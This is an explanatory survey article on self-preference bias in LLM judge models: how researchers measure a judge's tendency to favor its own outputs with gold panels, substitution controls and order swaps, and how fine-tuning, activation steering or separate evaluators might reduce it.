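# Fine-tuning and activation steering to reduce self-preference in judge models

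## Judge models, self-preference and the places to intervene

A judge model is a language model that grades text. Given a question, one or more answers and grading instructions, it returns a score or picks the better answer. Developers rely on judge models because human graders are slow and expensive, and because much of what chatbots write, such as summaries, letters and advice, has no answer key. But the same models also write the kinds of text they grade, and many of them choose their own text over someone else's more often than its quality warrants. Researchers call this self-preference. They have tried to remove it by retraining the judge, adding a correction to its internal activity while it runs, or replacing it with a model trained specifically to evaluate.

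### What a judge does

The practice got its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge (LLM for "large language model"), from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which described two basic formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In individual scoring, it sees one answer and grades it. Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as systems are added, since twenty systems make 190 pairs per question. Individual scoring requires only one judgment per answer, but it can miss small differences between two good answers, and its grades are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge changes.

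A verdict usually contains more information than the single word the judge prints. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, told the judge to answer only "1" or "2", read off the probabilities of those two tokens and rescaled them to add up to one. A judge can then favor the first text at 0.55 or at 0.95, and the two cases stay distinct. For individual scoring they asked for a grade from one to five and took the average weighted by probability:

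rating = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5)

A judge that puts 0.7 on "4" and 0.3 on "5" thus gives a rating of 4.3.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched one another, and benchmark builders began using models as judges. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists leaderboards, quality control and the training of other models among the current uses of judge models. Some systems also use their verdicts to choose which of several models handles a query. In all these settings, a judge that favors its own writing can push the wrong model up the ranking.

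Self-preference matters more when a judge's verdicts are used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. In *Focal Reward* (2026), that reward comes from a judge that compares attempts in pairs, criterion by criterion. *AudioRSI* (2026) uses a copy of the model under training as the judge. Each attempt earns the average of the judge's verdicts comparing it with the other attempts, plus a reward for reaching the right answer. All the attempts come from one model, so the judge can't unfairly favor its own work over another model's. But anything the model overvalues in its own output is fed back into its training, and Panickssery and colleagues warn that such loops can amplify the bias.

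### Self-preference without a self

Panickssery and colleagues call a text the judge's own if the same underlying model produced it. This definition doesn't assume that the model has a notion of itself. Self-preference is a tendency in the judge's verdicts to favor its own outputs more than their quality warrants. Self-recognition is the ability to tell which outputs are its own. To measure it, researchers give the judge the same pair of texts it would compare for quality and ask which one it wrote.

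Self-recognition and self-preference can occur separately. A model might consistently choose its own summaries because it rates short, flat sentences highly and happens to write them, while doing no better than chance at naming the author. It might also identify its own work reliably and still grade it fairly. One family of remedies makes sense only if recognition causes preference, which is an empirical question.

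The phrase "beyond what their quality warrants" also matters, because a strong writer that picks its own text most of the time may be right. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct slightly underrated its own answers relative to a panel of three uninvolved models. Judging its answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen awarded itself 52.3% of the wins, while the panel awarded it 54.5%. Llama awarded Qwen only 50.0%, so a comparison of Qwen's and Llama's verdicts alone would have suggested mild favoritism by Qwen.

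Such a panel goes by the name of gold judges, and its majority vote serves as the reference verdict.

### Four possible verdicts

For example, *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write one-sentence summaries of news articles. Llama then judged which summary in each pair was better, and three gold judges from other model families voted on the same pairs.

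One article concerned Edinburgh's trams, which had begun running after years of delay. Llama's summary opened with the announcement of a judge-led inquiry into the project, while GPT-3.5's opened with the trams entering service and then mentioned the inquiry. Llama chose its own summary although the gold judges preferred GPT-3.5's, which makes this a case of illegitimate self-preference. On an article about a scan of a dinosaur skeleton, Llama again chose its own summary, but the gold judges agreed, so the self-preference was legitimate. On a third article, about painted models of the cartoon dog Gromit, both Llama and the gold judges preferred GPT-3.5's summary, which is classed as unbiased agreement.

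Barzdukas and colleagues sort verdicts into these three classes, but a fourth is possible. If Llama had rejected its dinosaur summary even though the gold judges preferred it, that would have been the opposite mistake. A judge that tends to do this shows self-deprecation.

| | Gold judges prefer Llama's summary | Gold judges prefer GPT-3.5's summary |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama picks its own** | legitimate self-preference | illegitimate self-preference |
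| **Llama picks GPT-3.5's** | self-deprecation | unbiased agreement |

The fourth cell matters because errors of opposite kinds can cancel. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write the judge's net bias as the rate at which it picks its own text minus the rate at which that text deserves to win, and split the result in two:

net bias = (1 − A)·I − A·(1 − L)

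Here A is the share of pairs in which the judge's own text is better, I is how often the judge picks its own text when it is worse, and L is how often it picks its own text when it is better. The first term is unearned credit and the second is unrecognized merit. Suppose Llama's summary is better in 60 of 100 pairs, and Llama wrongly picks its own summary in 10 of the other 40 and wrongly rejects it in 10 of the 60. It has then picked its own summary 60 times, so its net bias is zero despite 20 wrong verdicts. Yang and colleagues found self-deprecation, a bias against the judge's own text, in nine of twenty untreated judges.

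If a judge cannot tell which summary is better and guesses, some of its choices will fall in the illegitimate cell, so Roytburg and colleagues compare its behavior with how it treats equally poor texts by other models. The reference verdict can also be wrong. When Barzdukas and colleagues had people check 283 gold-judge decisions, the people agreed with the panel in 80.2% of cases overall, but in only 43.8% of the cases that counted as illegitimate self-preference, which is below the 50% expected from guessing between two summaries. The label "illegitimate" therefore means that the panel disagreed with the judge, and in that study it is weak evidence that the judge was wrong.

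### Position bias

Judges also have a position bias, meaning that their preferences depend partly on where a text appears in the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two answers, it preferred the first, and when they swapped the answers, it preferred the one that was now first. Position bias can be mistaken for self-preference when the judge's own text is in the favored position.

The standard remedy for order bias is to run the judge twice, swapping the order of the two answers. Researchers differ over what to do when the verdicts conflict. Zheng et al. count the result as a tie, while Panickssery et al. and Chen et al. average the two probabilities. Barzdukas et al. discard the pair of answers, which leaves a cleaner set of examples but restricts their findings to pairs where the judge's verdict stays the same in both orders.

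The reason swapping works is easiest to see in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one choice divided by the probability of the other. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, model a judge's log-odds as a sum of two parts. One part belongs to the texts and stays put under a swap, while the other belongs to the slot and changes sign:

own text first: ℓ₁ = 2θ + 2β

own text second: ℓ₂ = 2θ − 2β

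Adding the two lines isolates θ, the preference between the texts, and subtracting them isolates β, the pull of the position. Suppose Llama gives its tram summary a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The log-odds are about 2.20 and −0.41, so 2θ is 0.90 and 2β is 1.30. Position would then be contributing more to the verdict than the summaries do. With only one order, no amount of data on that pair could separate the two. (Note that θ still mixes the quality of the texts with any self-preference. Swapping removes the effect of position and nothing else.)

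Studies disagree on how much position bias affects recent judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that reversing the order of the answers produced inconsistent verdicts in 25% of cases for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found negligible position bias in all five judges tested, but the test used pairs of identical answers. Zheng and colleagues had already noticed that judges correctly call identical answers a tie but still change their verdicts when similar answers are swapped. Swapping the order is therefore still justified, particularly for summaries of the same article, which tend to be similar.

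Scoring texts individually avoids the usual form of position bias, since the judge grades only one text at a time. However, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shows that the order in which a prompt lists the possible grades shifts the grade a judge gives.

### Weights and activations

There are two ways to alter a judge from the inside, and they act on different things.

A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that it learned in training and that determine how it turns input into output. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples. For the tram article, an example might consist of the judge's prompt and the answer the gold judges gave. Fine-tuning measures how far the model's probabilities are from the desired answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this over many examples. The result is a new version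 of the judge that uses the altered weights in every task it performs afterwards.

Activations, by contrast, are the temporary numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each token has a list of numbers, or vector, that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. The vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into the probabilities for the next token, in this case "1" or "2".

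Steering intervenes on that path. At some chosen layer, the researcher adds a fixed vector v to the residual stream h:

h′ = h + α·v

The multiplier α sets the strength of the steering. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so setting α to zero restores the original judge. The method works only if v points from biased toward unbiased verdicts, and researchers usually try to find such a v by comparing the model's activations in the two situations. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can apply it only to models whose weights they hold. Fine-tuning is sometimes available through a company's interface, which is how Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5.

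### Where to intervene, and what can go wrong

One place to intervene is self-recognition. If Llama favors its tram summary because it recognizes the summary as its own, weakening that recognition should weaken the favoritism. Panickssery and colleagues found that self-recognition and self-preference are positively correlated across fine-tuned models, but they state that this doesn't prove causation. A competing explanation is that judges favor text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. If so, a judge could lose all ability to identify its own work and still prefer it.

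Another place to intervene is the verdict itself. This requires examples of the judge's errors and a reference to correct them against, but no theory of why the judge errs. Barzdukas and colleagues tried this with both steering and direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of fine-tuning that raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. They used the gold judges' choice as the preferred answer. The drawback is that the judge also learns the gold panel's mistakes, which the human check suggests are most common in the disputed cases.

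The last option leaves the original model unchanged and gives the grading to a separately trained evaluator. *JudgeLM* (2023) is an early example, and *FairJudge* (2026) lists several successors. Some evaluators write out verdicts, while others are reward models, which *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes as learned functions that map a question and an answer to a single number, usually with no explanation. An evaluator that never writes summaries has no summary of its own to favor, but it can still pick up bias from its training data. *JudgeLM* was trained on GPT-4's judgments, and any bias in them could well pass to it.

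Any of these interventions can overcorrect, turning legitimate self-preference into self-deprecation. A judge that always rejected its own text would show no illegitimate self-preference, but it would be useless. Measuring only the reduction in bias would miss this problem. Barzdukas and colleagues built steering vectors that overturned nearly all of the illegitimate verdicts, but also most of the legitimate ones.

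The other failure is a shift to a different cue. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models grade selections of story elements from a shared pool, so the judges saw no model's prose. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the analysis accounted for quality and for judges with little power to discriminate. With labels, it returned in another form, as judges scored a selection higher when it was labeled "your own selection" than when it was labeled "another language model", regardless of who had made it. Formatting could play the same role. Soumik found that four of five judges strongly preferred answers in markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) to plain prose with the same content. If a judge's own answers usually come in markdown, it can keep favoring them even when it can no longer recognize them as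 its own.

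## How much self-preference there is to remove

A judge that usually picks its own text may do so because it writes better than the other models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 medical questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the judges as a group also ranked its answers first by a wide margin, so most of that figure reflects good answers. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of the competing ones, but the other judges ranked its answers even lower.

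How often a judge picks its own answers therefore can't show bias without an estimate of how often those answers deserve to win. Ansari and colleagues used the other judges' rankings as a baseline. For each answer, they subtracted the rank given by the judge that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. By this measure, all eight judges favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol favored itself the most, ranking its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

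Raw scores would have led to a different conclusion. GPT-5.6 Terra graded its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but still ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. It is a strict grader in general, so its low scores for its own answers are little evidence of whether it is fair.

### Comparing the judge with a gold panel

Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to pairs of answers with their DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer, minus the share in which the gold judges pick that answer. Qwen2.5-72B scores −2.2 points because it picked its own answers slightly less often than the gold judges did.

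The reasoning behind the score starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning differences in quality into probabilities of winning. Let δ be the quality of the judge's own answer minus the quality of its rival's, and let b be the extra credit the judge gives its own work. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A fair judge then picks the answer with probability σ(δ) and a biased one with probability σ(δ + b), so that

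DBG = average over all pairs of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

If a judge's own answer is one unit worse than its rival's, the judge would pick its own 27% of the time if it were fair. A self-preference bonus of b = 0.5 raises that to 38%, and the DBG score is the difference, 11 points. Both rates account for the quality gap δ, so a model isn't penalized for writing well.

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as gold judges, and ran their main tests on AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests to chatbots. Larger judges mostly had self-preference scores closer to zero. When Qwen2.5 models compared their own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) scored 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1.

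The low scores are close to the limit of what the panel can measure. On 100 pairs that people also judged, the panel agreed with them 74% of the time. The panel gave the stronger model 66% of the wins, and people gave it 63%. That three-point gap is larger than the 14-billion-parameter model's score of 2.1 points. The panel's members may also share preferences. If all three mark down a style of writing that the judge happens to use, the judge's ordinary preference for that style will register as bias.

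The high scores have a different problem. The formula has a term for favoritism but none for incompetence. A judge that can't tell two answers apart will pick its own about half the time, whatever δ is. In the example above, such a judge would score 50 − 27 = 23 points, twice as many as the biased one, with no favoritism.

Roytburg and colleagues split net bias into (1 − A)·I − A·(1 − L), which shows where those points come from. A is again the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better, while I and L are how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse and when it is better. For a judge that tosses a coin for every pair, I and L are both 0.5. If its answers are better half the time, the bias is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, although half its verdicts are wrong. If its answers are better 8% of the time, the bias is 0.46 − 0.04 = 0.42, almost exactly the score of the smallest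 Qwen2.5 model.

Guessing could also explain some of the medical rankings, but not the biggest effects. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would put its own at 4.5 on average. The other judges place Qwen3.8-27B's answers around seventh, so guessing would raise its ranking of its own answers and may explain some of its small self-preference (0.32 places). Guessing would lower Claude Opus 5's ranking of its own answers. It would leave GPT-5.6 Sol's answers about where the other judges put them, so it can't explain that model's jump of three places.

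### Swapping in another model's inferior answer

Whether a judge is guessing is something one can test, by looking at how it votes on equally bad answers that it didn't write. Roytburg and colleagues begin with the pairs in which the judge's own answer lost to a reference answer, according to the gold judges or an answer key. For each one, they find another model's answer to the same question that also lost to that reference. They put it in place of the judge's own answer and ask the judge to vote again. The measure of self-preference is the difference between the two votes:

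excess = P(judge picks its own losing answer) − P(judge picks the other model's losing answer)

The panel preferred GPT-3.5's summary of the Edinburgh trams article to Llama's. The control would have Llama compare GPT-3.5's summary with a third model's summary that had also lost to it. If Llama gave its own summary a probability of 0.62 and the third model's 0.55, only the difference of 0.07 would count as self-preference. The remaining 0.55 is the probability Llama would give a losing summary of that article regardless of who wrote it.

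Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier sets of experiments with this control, including those of Chen and colleagues and those in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025). The latter is a study of whether self-preference is a harmful bias or a sign that the judge's answers are better. For that one, they used mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, which can be checked with an answer key or a test program. Over 37,448 evaluation pairs, only about 10% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control.

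That average hides a wide spread, because a judge that ends up below zero counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset in the paper's main table, 28 still show a statistically significant excess and 21 come out at zero or below. Four of them give an idea of the range:

| Judge and task | Picks its own losing answer | Picks another model's losing answer | Excess (points) |
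|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, everyday requests (AlpacaEval) | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, everyday requests (AlpacaEval) | 39.1% | 32.3% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

The smallest Qwen model was guessing. It votes for a losing answer half the time, no matter who wrote it, and the 41.7 points it scored against the gold panel contain no detectable favoritism. Llama-3.1-8B does favor itself, but only about a sixth as much as its uncorrected rate suggests. After correction, Qwen2.5-72B keeps nearly a third of its original rate, and larger models generally keep more than small ones, which reverses the earlier impression that bigger judges are safer.

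The confidence of the votes points the same way. Roytburg and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy, which for a vote with probability p is

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

The uncertainty measure equals one when the judge is split evenly and zero when it is certain. Judges that were unsure about their own losing answers were about equally unsure about the answers substituted for them, with a correlation of 0.85 across experiments. If judges cast these votes because they recognized their own work, they would probably be more confident about their own answers than about the substitutes.

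### How good are the matches?

The control is only as good as the substitutes, which are matched only loosely. Two answers count as "equally inferior" if both lost to the same reference, even if one lost narrowly and the other badly.

GPT-4's result is probably a case of this. The substitutes for its summaries came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all of them large models that appeared more than a year after GPT-4. Their losing summaries may well have been better than GPT-4's losing summaries, in which case voting for them more often was good judgment. So the −17.8 is poor evidence that GPT-4 underrates itself. (It also rests on only 59 examples.)

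A mismatch in the other direction, with substitutes from weaker models, would inflate the excess, because a strong model's wrong answer is likely to be more convincing to any judge than a weak model's. Qwen2.5-72B was one of the strongest models in its test, so its substitutes probably came mostly from weaker ones. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by allowing substitutes only from the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Averaged over the mathematics, programming and multiple-choice tasks, the excess for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 12.8 points to 7.9. For Qwen2.5-32B it fell from 11.6 to 3.9, which is about one standard error from zero.

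In another check, they kept only substitutes that gave the same final answer as the judge, so the two texts shared a mistake but differed in reasoning and wording. The excess for Qwen2.5-72B was again 7.9 points, while for Llama-3.3-70B it rose from 4.4 to 13.5. Roytburg and colleagues take these checks as confirmation of their main result. The checks do confirm the broad pattern that small judges stay near zero and some large ones stay above it, but the size of the excess for any particular judge depends considerably on how one picks the substitutes.

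A further problem on open-ended tasks is that models supply the labels. If the gold judges wrongly marked the judge's own answer as the loser, the judge was right to vote for it, and the pair doesn't belong in the test. Mathematics and programming tasks avoid this, and the excess on them is mostly small. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it averages close to zero. But seven of the eleven judges showed a significant excess on MMLU, which also has an answer key, so bad labels can't fully explain the remaining excess.

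Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found some of the strongest evidence that a real bias survives this kind of control. Their judges decided whether a text met a single requirement, such as containing no commas or passing a particular test of a program. Software could check the same requirement, so the right verdict was known. They took the requirements that a text had failed and counted how often the judge passed it anyway:

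ratio = (false passes on the judge's own failures) / (average rate of false passes on unrelated models' failures)

A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient toward its own outputs and others'. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, eight of twelve judges had ratios significantly above 1, and GPT-5's reached 20.

A ratio of 20 isn't comparable to an excess of 20 points. GPT-5's verdicts on the code were right 97% of the time, and a ratio of 20 could mean false-pass rates of 20% and 1% or of 2% and 0.1%. The ratio could also have a cause other than favoritism. A model that misses a certain kind of bug when it writes a program will probably miss it again when it reads the program, and its own failed programs are the ones with bugs it missed. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias persists when they control for the difficulty of the problem, but that control wouldn't rule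 out a blind spot specific to one model.

The result also varies by task. On IFEval, whose requirements concern the form of a text, only two judges were clearly above 1. Guey and Bougault (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, with four models that revised texts against checkable instructions. On HealthBench, where the judges assessed medical conversations and a panel of models supplied the reference verdicts, GPT-5 was at 1.54 and Llama 4 Maverick was at 0.71, which means that Llama was stricter with its own failures than with those of other models.

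### Pairs of equal quality

Yang and colleagues look for pairs of answers in which the judge's own is as good as the other, so a fair judge would have no reason to favor either.

Twenty models answered 100 requests from AlpacaEval. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, only scored the answers, from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. For example, when asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking recommended tying a bag of vinegar around it. Their answers averaged 9.25 and 9.375, so the pair was included in the test.

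The judge sees each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Its bias is

β = ρ − ρ₀

ρ is the share of pairs of equal answers in which the judge picks its own answer both times. For the baseline ρ₀, the researchers use pairs of equal answers by two other models and designate one of the models as the target in advance. ρ₀ is the share of those pairs in which the judge picks the target's answer both times. The difference, β = ρ − ρ₀, is positive when the judge favors its own answers and negative when it disfavors them. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, for a β of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, for a β of −0.229.

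A judge that guesses can look impartial, so Yang and colleagues also gave each model 100 pairs in which one answer was at least 2.5 points better. Thirteen of the twenty models passed by picking the better answer at least 80% of the time.

| | Favor their own answers | No clear bias | Disfavor their own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passed the competence check** | LongCat-Flash-Chat (+0.307), DeepSeek-V3.2 (+0.226), Gemma-3-27B (+0.152), Qwen3-235B-Thinking (+0.124), Grok-3-Mini (+0.100), Qwen3-235B (+0.090) | Grok-4-Fast (+0.035), DeepSeek-V3-0324 (+0.024) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (−0.229), Hunyuan-A13B (−0.152), Llama-3.3-70B (−0.151), Kimi-Dev-72B (−0.117), Kimi-Linear-48B (−0.043) |
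| **Failed it** | Gemma-3-12B (+0.181), GLM-4.5-Air (+0.095) | Llama-3.2-3B (−0.001) | Kimi-K2-Thinking (−0.102), DeepSeek-R1 (−0.097), Llama-3.1-8B (−0.060), Mistral-Nemo (−0.052) |

Eight models favor themselves, nine disfavor themselves and three show no clear bias either way. Among the competent judges the split is six, five and two. A treatment that pushed all of these judges away from their own answers would make five of the thirteen worse. (The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose is a prompt that has the judge compare the answers on five separate qualities before it decides, and it reduced β by 31.5% on average in four judges that favored themselves.)

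The answers paired as equals may still differ in quality, because the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the permitted gap. Averaging their scores helps, and when people sorted 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality, their grouping matched the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs, most of them chosen to be difficult. The results for LongCat-Flash-Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also barely changed when the permitted gap went from zero to 0.75. Random scoring errors would mostly cancel out over a thousand pairs, but errors that depend on which model wrote the answer would not. If the two scoring models consistently underrated LongCat's way of writing, LongCat's answers would be better than the ones they were paired with, and its preference for its own answers would be partly justified.

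The baseline also corrects for less than Yang and colleagues say. They argue that subtracting it removes general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, because those tastes affect all pairs alike. But the baseline includes each pair of outside answers twice, with each answer as the target once, and the judge can consistently pick only one of the two. So ρ₀ is roughly half the share of pairs in which the judge keeps its verdict when the order changes, whatever its tastes are. That share is about 87% for LongCat and about 21% for DeepSeek-R1. The subtraction is useful for correcting for judges whose verdicts depend on the order, but it doesn't correct for a judge that likes bulleted lists and also writes them. Such a judge would get a positive β even if it favored other models' bulleted lists just as much as its own.

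The substitution control is open to the same objection, since another model's losing answer may not share the judge's style. Ansari and colleagues found that judges moved the two answers from their own model family up by an average of 1.27 places, about as much as they moved their own answer alone. A shared family style could produce that, but the average includes the judge's own answer, so it can't separate a preference for the family's style from one for the judge's own answer. A preference for text like the judge's own remains after all these corrections. Whether authorship itself contributes to it is a separate question, and Chae and colleagues describe the mechanism behind this remaining preference as still contested.

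The direction of a model's measured bias can depend on the method. Llama-3.3-70B disfavors its own answers to everyday requests in the test of equal pairs, but under the substitution control it has the largest excess of any judge on multiple-choice questions, at 23.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the most negative β of all twenty models, yet Pombal and colleagues found it 1.78 times as likely to pass its own faulty code as faulty code from unrelated models. Some of this must come from differences between the methods, but the direction can also change with the task under a single method. Llama-3.3-70B's excess under the substitution control is slightly negative on mathematics, so a bias measured on one task is a poor guide to what needs correcting on another.

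### What a correction would learn from these examples

Retraining or steering a judge to reduce self-preference requires examples of it. The obvious ones are the cases that Barzdukas and colleagues class as illegitimate self-preference, in which the panel rejects the judge's verdict. Human checks raised doubts about these labels, and even a correct label doesn't show whether the judge chose its own answer out of favoritism or by guessing.

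For Llama-3.1-8B, the model used in the steering experiments, the difference could be large. On AlpacaEval, it gave its own losing answers 39.1% of the vote and other models' losing answers 32.3%. If those figures held for the news summaries used in the steering experiments, about five sixths of the votes counted as "self-preferring" mistakes would have gone the same way with another model's text in place of its own. Roytburg and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the steering experiments, warn that interventions built on such examples may target the wrong thing. They didn't test Llama on news summaries, so the actual share is unknown.

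A steering vector comes from the average difference in activations between two groups of examples. If one group consists mostly of pairs the judge found hard and the other of pairs it found easy, the vector may track the difference between doubt and confidence and have little to do with who wrote which text. Fine-tuning on the same examples would teach the judge to agree with the panel on hard pairs, which might be useful in itself. But in every one of those examples the right answer is also the text the judge didn't write, so a model can fit them all by learning to reject its own work.

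A judge's uncertainty also makes a treatment look more powerful than it is. If a judge gives its own summary a probability of 0.52, a slight push will change its verdict, and the push may work even in a fairly arbitrary direction. A high flip rate on such pairs would show that the judge's original preferences were weak.

The control suggests a better way to choose training examples, which is to keep only pairs where the judge prefers its own losing answer but rejects comparable answers from other models. This requires extra answers and verdicts, and it leaves fewer examples to train on. Qwen2.5-72B, which had one of the clearest biases in the comparison, had only 50 losing answers on MMLU even before this filtering.

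The same control can change whether a remedy appears to work. Roytburg and colleagues applied it to chain-of-thought prompting, in which the judge reasons step by step before it votes. Earlier work had credited this method with reducing self-preference. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, the uncorrected rate at which the judge picked its own wrong answers fell slightly, from 49.7% to 46.6%, but its excess over the control doubled, from 9.4 percentage points to 18.9. The 9.4-point excess rests on only 29 examples and narrowly misses statistical significance, so the doubling may be partly luck.

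## Fine-tuning that changes self-recognition

Panickssery and colleagues suggested that weakening a judge's self-recognition would also weaken its self-preference. This approach is appealing partly because training on authorship requires only a record of which model wrote each text, whereas training a judge to give better verdicts requires reference verdicts that may be wrong.

Most of the experiments trained models to recognize their own summaries better, rather than worse, and then tested whether the models also came to prefer those summaries more.

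### Training a model to recognize its own summaries

Panickssery and colleagues used 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets. XSUM has one-sentence summaries, while CNN/DailyMail has three or four short highlights per article. Every article came with a human summary, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each wrote another. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles from one dataset and kept the other 500 for testing. In each training example, the model received an article, its own summary and a summary from another source, and had to identify which summary it had written.

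The model had to answer "1" or "2", and training adjusted its weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss on that one token:

loss = −log p(correct number)

A model's loss is 0.69 when it gives the correct number a probability of 0.5, and falls to 0.11 when the probability is 0.9. Nothing in the examples concerned quality.

The researchers then measured recognition and preference separately on the test pairs. The scores below are the average probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to its own summary, over both orders of each pair.

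| Training of GPT-3.5 | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | Preference, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Authorship, on XSUM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Authorship, on CNN/DailyMail | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Length, on CNN/DailyMail | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Vowel count, on CNN/DailyMail | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
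| Readability, on CNN/DailyMail | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Always "1" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Before training, GPT-3.5 could barely recognize its own summaries. Fine-tuning it to identify who wrote XSUM summaries raised its recognition score on that dataset from 0.54 to 0.90 and its preference score from 0.58 to 0.90. Both scores also rose on CNN/DailyMail, which this version was not trained on, so it had learned more than the answers for particular articles. The test summaries were the same before and after training, so better writing can't explain the increases.

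The evidence from Llama 2 is weaker, so the argument rests mostly on GPT-3.5. Panickssery and colleagues report over 90% accuracy for both models, but Llama 2's average recognition score on the dataset it had trained on was only 0.45 for XSUM and 0.59 for CNN/DailyMail. Its detailed results also contradict each other. The version trained on XSUM has a recognition score of 0.79 on CNN/DailyMail, yet its answer reportedly changed with the order of the summaries in 92% of those pairs. A pair whose answer changes can score at most 0.75, so the average couldn't have exceeded about 0.76.

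### What the control runs show

Any training on questions with the answers "1" and "2" might change a model's preferences, whatever the questions are about. To check this, Panickssery and colleagues trained further versions to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. They also trained one version to always answer "1" and another to answer at random.

None of these tasks mentions authorship, but several changed self-recognition substantially. After learning to pick the longer CNN/DailyMail summary, GPT-3.5 gave its own summary a probability of only 0.17 when asked which one it had written, much worse than guessing. It probably kept choosing the longer text, which was usually someone else's. Its preference for its own summaries fell to 0.19.

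The control runs fall on roughly the same line as the runs trained on authorship when recognition is plotted against preference. Panickssery and colleagues take this as evidence that the link between recognition and preference isn't a side effect of one kind of training. A simpler possible explanation is that the models stopped distinguishing the two questions, which shared a system prompt, a layout and a closing instruction. After hundreds of similar examples, a model may apply the rule it has learned to any question that looks alike, which would make the two scores match.

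The verdicts of the version trained on XSUM authorship fit this explanation well. It chose its own summary in both orders in 84.8% of XSUM pairs when asked which summary it had written, and in 85.1% when asked which it preferred. But a version trained on length with XSUM articles still treated the two questions differently. It changed its authorship answer with the order in 60% of pairs and its preference answer in only 16%.

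The "always 1" version lies on the line because of how its scores are averaged. It gives its own summary a probability of 1 when that summary comes first and 0 when it comes second, which averages to 0.5 on both questions. By these measures it neither recognizes nor favors its own work, but it also can no longer judge anything. Low scores on both axes are therefore not enough to show that a treatment works.

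Panickssery and colleagues also point out a limit to what such controls can rule out. If a model recognizes its own summaries by their length, then training it on length also changes its self-recognition, so the result doesn't contradict their hypothesis. That is fair, but it means that a control that changes self-recognition and self-preference scores together can't count against the hypothesis.

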